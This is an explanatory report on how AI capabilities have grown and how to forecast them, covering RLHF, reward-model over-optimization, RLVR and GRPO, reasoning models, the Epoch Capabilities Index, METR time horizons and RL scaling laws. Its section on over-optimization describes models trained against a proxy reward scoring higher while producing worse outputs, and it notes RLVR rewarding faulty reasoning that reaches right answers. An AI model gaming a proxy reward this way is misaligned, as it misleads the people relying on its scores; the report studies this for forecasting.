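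*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures access by looking for the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program's length includes any examples, prompts or extra weights it contains. If a short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, was enough for the open model Olmo3-32B to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

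They also compared a smaller version, Olmo3-7B, at different stages of training. With random weights, the model never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits, or some 600 kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely raised the score. Post-training therefore greatly shortened the program needed for a high score, which pretraining had already made possible.

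The experiment covers post-training as a whole, and the models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect. Some evidence also suggests that post-training does more than improve access. The best score of another model, SmolLM3, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites research in which the gains from post-training kept growing as developers added data, which would be surprising if the model were only learning a format.

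For a forecaster, whether more feedback keeps producing more progress matters more than where the ability came from. If it does, the forecast should include the number of human comparisons alongside compute and data; otherwise, it should treat RLHF as a one-time gain.

### Over-optimization

The reward model only approximates what people want, so training too hard against it makes the outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization improved their model's summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were higher for the summaries that people liked less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

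Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the results. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

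They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the improvement in the gold score is

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy and gold scores diverge. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in InstructGPT's objective.) Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives a peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the largest improvement is 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the entire improvement is gone. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no problem.

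Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for drift worked no better than stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger language model gained less from the feedback than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

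The curve could be extrapolated even though it bends. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A straight line through the early, rising part would have been badly wrong. The experiment leaves out one source of error, which is that human raters sometimes choose answers that only look good. The gold model's scores can't be wrong in this way because they define what counts as good in the experiment.

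Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, developers train the language model directly on the human comparisons, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

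Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of feedback. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{ln M, K})

The smaller of the two sets the limit. More comparisons do not help if the model is not allowed to drift far enough to use them, and drifting beyond about ln M risks over-optimization. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a model with 70 billion parameters took the place of the human.

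The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million, with K raised to match, would increase the gain by only about 22%. On this evidence, RLHF was a new training method, but adding comparisons soon gave small returns. A forecaster in 2023 had good reason to move the usefulness curve upwards, but little reason to expect more comparisons alone to make it steeper.

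### Later changes to the recipe

Developers have since made human feedback simpler and cheaper to use. DPO removed the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes another method, KTO, which needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable, so raters don't have to compare two. Developers have also replaced some human raters with AI models. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", published in December 2022, a model judges which answers are less harmful according to written principles.

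Demand for skilled human work grew at the same time. According to Vedder, AI companies bought much of their post-training data from firms such as Scale AI and Surge, which employed educated English speakers to write expert answers. Vedder says the main bottleneck became producing and checking enough of this material.

Learning human preferences, directly or indirectly, was still a typical step in post-training in 2026, according to Aouad and colleagues. By then developers had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which relies on automatic checks. Essays and advice usually can't be checked this way, so developers still depend on someone's judgement of which answer is better.

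## Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

In 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces human judges with automatic checks, let developers improve models in two ways they had hardly used before, by using more compute for reinforcement learning and by letting models think longer before answering. The two best-known measures of general AI progress began to rise faster that same year.

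### How RLVR works

Developers start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
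3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average answers become more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

A widely used version of the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in early 2024. If the model writes G answers with rewards r1 to rG, the "advantage" of answer i is

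A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r1…rG) / (standard deviation of r1…rG)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve sometimes.

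PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because training checks only the final answer. If the model is right more often when it reviews its earlier steps, training makes it review them more often. The method also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, like the reasoning in some of Minerva's solutions.

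### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It has never published the full training method. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI took an existing base model and trained it with reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data.

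OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, and that o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. A majority vote over 64 answers per problem raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the exam rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for thinking. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

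DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of its training. In a preliminary experiment called R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO to a base model without first showing it any worked examples. Accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length.

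Training and thinking time reinforce each other. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that writing out the steps made models less accurate, so extra thinking time helped little until training had made the thinking useful. Developers then increased both quickly. OpenAI reported using ten times as much of each for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to new tasks, shows how badly reasoning models could upset an extrapolation. Its creator, François Chollet, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that the best score had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At that pace, it would have taken more than half a century to reach the 75.7% that o3 scored in December 2024. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, o3 scored 87.5%. A linear extrapolation was always a poor guide when scores were so close to zero,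 and OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, which may explain some of the gain. Single benchmarks often jump in this way, so evidence of a general acceleration has to come from broader measures.

### Two measures of general progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its formula as

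expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turned reward differences into preferences in the Bradley-Terry model. The number a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%.

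Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, using results from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. This lets it compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and pays skilled people to attempt them against the clock. The typical task has about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurements and uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI on the tasks several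 times and fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If β were 0.7 (an invented value), a model with a horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. How long the AI itself takes plays no part in the calculation.

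### The break of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. The fitted line steepened by 90% in April 2024. METR's trend steepened by 40% in October 2024.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the best reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. Extending the slower trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 146 for June 2026, but the best model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.

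Reasoning models could still be the cause of the acceleration, even though April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview, because the April date may be a product of the fitting method. On Epoch's published scores, the line for reasoning models starts roughly 5 points above the other line in September 2024. A fit that requires the old and new segments to meet cannot show this jump, so it has to start the steeper segment earlier. The gap between the two lines shrinks by 8 points a year going backwards, so they meet in early 2024, close to Epoch's date.

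DeepSeek's models provide a cleaner comparison, because the company built R1 on the same base model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI, and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7. Their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 6 points a year, a gain of that size would have taken about 13 months.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful test for an acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past data, with t as time and the other letters as constants:

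| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that join at a date chosen from the data | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
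| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Infinite capability at date t0 |

They applied these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon already means that the horizon is growing exponentially.

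A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. In an expanding-window test, they fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure, and the researchers compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and dropped observations in turn to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

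Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Clements and Hendry's terms, both the level and the slope had shifted. But several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysis is much better evidence that progress sped up than of the exact shape of the curve.

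A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, a setup that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. This result would be consistent with an acceleration limited to skills that developers train directly. However, the data includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a modest break in the trend could easily go unnoticed.

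The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easiest. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. It also notes that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so comparing the curves cannot separate their effects.

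The split had another limitation as a forecasting tool. It did better partly because the researchers knew which models belonged on which line. In early 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so a forecaster using the same curve would have had only the old trend.

### The old trend without the thinking

Making models answer at once, without a chain of thought (CoT), is one way to isolate the effect of thinking time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, and estimated how long the questions would take a human. GPT-5.5 was 50% reliable on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer with that reliability had doubled about once a year since 2019.

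Until GPT-4, horizons with and without a chain of thought grew at similar rates. Since then, METR's horizons, which allow models to think, have grown about twice as fast. This resembles the invented example in which the coefficient on the old input stayed the same while a new input raised the score. The old trend seems to have continued, and most of the acceleration came from what the models did with their thinking time.

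The two series use different tasks, so the ratio between them is only approximate. Some of Redwood's questions also test memory more than reasoning. Reasoning models may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, which would lower the most recent figures and exaggerate the gap.

### Flat loss and rising scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety limits. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss itself.

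The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

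The ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 129 for GPT-4o, 147 for o3 and 153 for GPT-5.2. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The gains from reasoning also appeared on difficult mathematics and programming tests, unlike most of the gains from RLHF.

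The pattern reversed in 2026, when pretraining loss began to fall faster but the ECI stayed on its trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's series and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR suggested an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability once both can use more tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

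The drop in loss may also reflect changes at OpenAI more than progress across the field. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. A third possibility is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code without an equal gain elsewhere.

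Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested that last worry on models whose weights anyone can download. Losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and the choice among them did not change the result. Ivanov then fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Even after the first jump, roughly half of their progress may have come from sources that pretraining loss does not capture. Companies with the most advanced closed models may divide their effort differently.

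### Whether the measures created the break

Lewis doubts that anyone can tell whether AI has accelerated, because no measure of capability has an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, every unit represents the same amount. Without one, the shape of a progress curve depends on which scale is used. Four successive models that score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one scale seem to improve steadily. If another scale gives them 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, they seem to accelerate, although both scales rank them in the same order.

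The two main measures look very different for this reason, with METR's horizons growing exponentially and the ECI growing roughly in a straight line. But Lewis shows that the logarithm of the horizon is nearly proportional to the share of METR's tasks a model completes, with each additional 6% of the tasks adding about one doubling. Treating minutes of horizon as units of ability therefore leads to odd conclusions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so the step between them would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

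Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long tasks take people instead of from AI. The time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in an AI's ability could look exponential when measured in human hours.

This argument weakens claims about exact rates, such as "two to three times as fast", more than it weakens the comparison between V3 and R1. Changing the scale could shrink or stretch the gap between them, but could not put V3 ahead.

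#### Changes in the tests

Lewis also suggests, more specifically, that new benchmarks could explain the break. Many appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are particularly good. They have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier benchmarks, so the same small gain in ability raises the score more. As they came to dominate the index, they may have shifted what it measures as "general capability" towards the strengths of the newest models.

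METR's task set similarly combines two kinds of tasks. The shortest quarter are single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project succeeds only if many steps in a row do, so a small gain per step becomes a large gain overall, as with Schaeffer's ten-token answers. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply. METR's trend steepens at about the point where the best models had mastered the short tasks and further gains depended on the projects. The ECI and METR's trend may thus share a flaw, in which case their agreement is weak confirmation of the acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no acceleration, which Lewis notes also fits this explanation.

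Nguyen and Fithian found a different irregularity in METR's data. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that was the same for every AI. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means that, for an AI, a half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's method did.

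This irregularity is unlikely to have caused the acceleration. In the flat region, a small gain in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot, so progress should look slower once models pass 30 minutes. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the region in 2023, and METR's original estimate put o1 above it, at about 40 minutes, by December 2024. The flat region would therefore have exaggerated progress before the break and hidden some of the acceleration afterward. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the long-run exponential growth, since the horizons are estimated without using release dates.

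Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans matters more for individual models' time horizons than for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

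#### Two companies, two dates

If the ECI simply became more sensitive above a certain score, every company's progress should seem to speed up as its models passed that score. That is not quite what happened. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 2024 break was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models show a break of similar size only in late 2025. Epoch's scores for each company's best model so far show the difference:

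| End of month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 126 | 120 |
| February 2024 | 126 | 127 |
| August 2024 | 129 | 130 |
| December 2024 | 143 | 134 |
| September 2025 | 150 | 147 |
| June 2026 | 162 | 162 |

OpenAI's best score rose by about 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to August 2024, then by almost 14 points in four months. Anthropic's best score rose fairly steadily from July 2023 to September 2025, by around 12 points a year. It then rose by about 15 points in nine months. Anthropic passed through the same range of scores as OpenAI without the same sudden jump.

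This evidence counts against the idea that the scale merely stretched at one point. It counts less against Lewis's other idea, that the new tests favoured particular skills, because OpenAI was the first to train heavily for those skills. Even if Lewis is right about the tests, OpenAI's models would have improved suddenly at mathematics and programming, and only the inference from those subjects to "general capability" would be in doubt. The early trend is also uncertain because it depends on few models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

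### Claude Mythos Preview

A second possible break appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. On this version, Mythos scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which was two months older. That gain would have taken about six months on the previous trend.

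Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, an increase of 86%. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than four times as fast. The second estimate covers such a short period that shifting a single release date could change it greatly. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but withheld the details.

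Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. This suggests that Mythos was an unusual model and that the pace of progress had not changed. But Mythos belongs to a different model family from Opus. If Mythos is a larger model, a forecaster who plots both on one trend line may mistake the effect of model size for faster progress. Opus 4.7 also could not have benefited much from Mythos as a research assistant, because it came too soon afterward.

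METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal models that outsiders cannot test, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR argued against a jump in Anthropic's scores with no change in slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart of those scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025 and was the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, adding a second doubling of speed to the industry's trend would be a mistake.

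Epoch's public scores give some support to that view, because the Mythos class was a large advance for Anthropic but raised the industry's best score by an ordinary amount. Claude Fable 5, a model of that class that Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5. That was almost 5 points more than Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, but less than one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April.

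## What experiments show about the returns to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, but outsiders could not repeat the measurement. Other researchers have since run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on open models with known amounts of compute. In their experiments, the returns were fairly predictable over small increases in compute, and performance levelled off in the longest runs. The researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities.

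### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. In most runs they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. Every 100 training steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. The researchers fitted the average share of right answers, R, to

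R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and R0 is the score before it starts. A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. On a logarithmic compute axis, this is an S-curve.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. The last column of the table gives the values on a straight line through the first two scores.

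| Compute | Score on the S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Cmid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cmid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 × Cmid | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 × Cmid | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 × Cmid | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Up to ten times Cmid, the line and the curve stay within about two points of each other, a gap that is easy to mistake for noise. At 100 times Cmid, the line is 13 points too high. The real curves flattened sooner than this one because B was usually between 1.6 and 2.4. When B is 1.9, a model has made 99% of its gain by ten times Cmid.

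The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, leaving out the unstable start, and it closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 64.5%. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. A power law fitted to the same first-half data from the long run did much worse, giving a ceiling of 100% although the model was levelling off near 65%. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed the same.

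These forecasts were easier than they sound because most of the gain came before the period they covered. According to the published constants for the longest run (a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.7), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by the end. The forecast covered only about 5% of the gain, and the one for Scout covered about 8%. The runs confirm that scores level off as the formula predicts, but they do not show that a forecaster could have found the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

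### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know which training choices change A and which only change how quickly a model gets there. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied it:

| Set-up | Ceiling (A) | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Limit on answer length raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
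| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. A developer who compared the set-ups after a short run would have chosen one with a lower ceiling.

In an earlier version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. One copy of the model writes answers and another learns from them. The copies run on different software, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities, and small numerical errors distort that ratio.

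Changing the loss function from DAPO to CISPO also raised it considerably. With DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, the model stops learning from a token once the token's probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO limits the token's influence but lets the model keep learning from it.

Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how to average the loss over answers, how to scale the advantages, and which problems to drop once the model had mastered them. Running the two copies at the same time, with frequent updates between them, also mostly saved compute.

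The division between the two kinds of choice is not fixed, however. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, every version had the same ceiling to within the 0.02 they treat as noise. Even the precision fix, which had earlier added nine points, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout. As with Gundlach's "retro" transformer, the effect of one change depended on the rest of the recipe.

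Some recipes broke down before their performance levelled off. A standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model's score on competitive programming problems suddenly fell as training continued. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimizer and the reference model, which the algorithm uses to measure how far the trained model has drifted. A curve fitted to results from before such a collapse does not predict it.

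### Laws without a ceiling

The straight line in the first table is an example of the log-linear law,

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

where b and Cref are fitted constants. Like Amodei's illustrative line, it has no ceiling.

A third formula describes errors instead of right answers. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. If L is the share of problems that a model gets wrong, they found

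log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

where N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the model's learning efficiency. In one of their fits, Kmax is 0.135 and N0 is 13.1 billion. Ten times the compute then removes about 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model and 23% of those of a 72-billion-parameter one. However large the model, it would never remove more than 27%. This limit applies to the rate of learning and not to the score, which could still approach 100%.

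The law fitted closely, with an R² above 0.99, and a version fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results. It also fitted Llama 3 models. But it has the same form as the power law with a ceiling of 100% that misled Khatri and colleagues on a longer run. Tan and colleagues noticed an S-shape in their data, and in their appendix they offer an alternative formula in which errors level off above zero.

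The most direct comparison of the S-curve and the log-linear law comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Both laws fitted the early data well. On the later data, the log-linear law did better for the model trained only on mathematics, which kept improving. The model trained on the mixture levelled off, so the S-curve did better and the log-linear forecasts overshot by a growing margin. Predictions were highly reliable for mathematics and the average of all the tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

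Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the similarity. In their simplified description, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training makes valid strategies more likely. Both laws approximate this process closely over a short stretch of training. The result supports using either law for nearby predictions, but not for distant ones.

The fitted ceilings were fragile. For the mixture-trained model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling A was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps, even though both fits used the same scores. In another case, A went to 100%, the highest value they allowed.

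They did not test beyond twice the fitted compute, so the results do not show how far the forecasts can be extended before they fail. Khatri's longest extrapolation was to 2.8 times the fitted compute, whereas the Marin team predicted the loss of a pretraining run at 300 times. OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 was already larger than any extrapolation in these reinforcement learning tests.

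### Whether RLVR adds abilities

RLVR can reinforce only answers that the model produces. This raises a version of the earlier question about human feedback, which is whether the training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers have tried to settle it with pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

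pass@N = average over problems of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Pass@1 is the ordinary score, and pass@N for large N shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@1,024 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, but with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% while pass@1,024 falls to 50%.

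*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

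Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

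They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, known as distillation, did raise its scores at every N.

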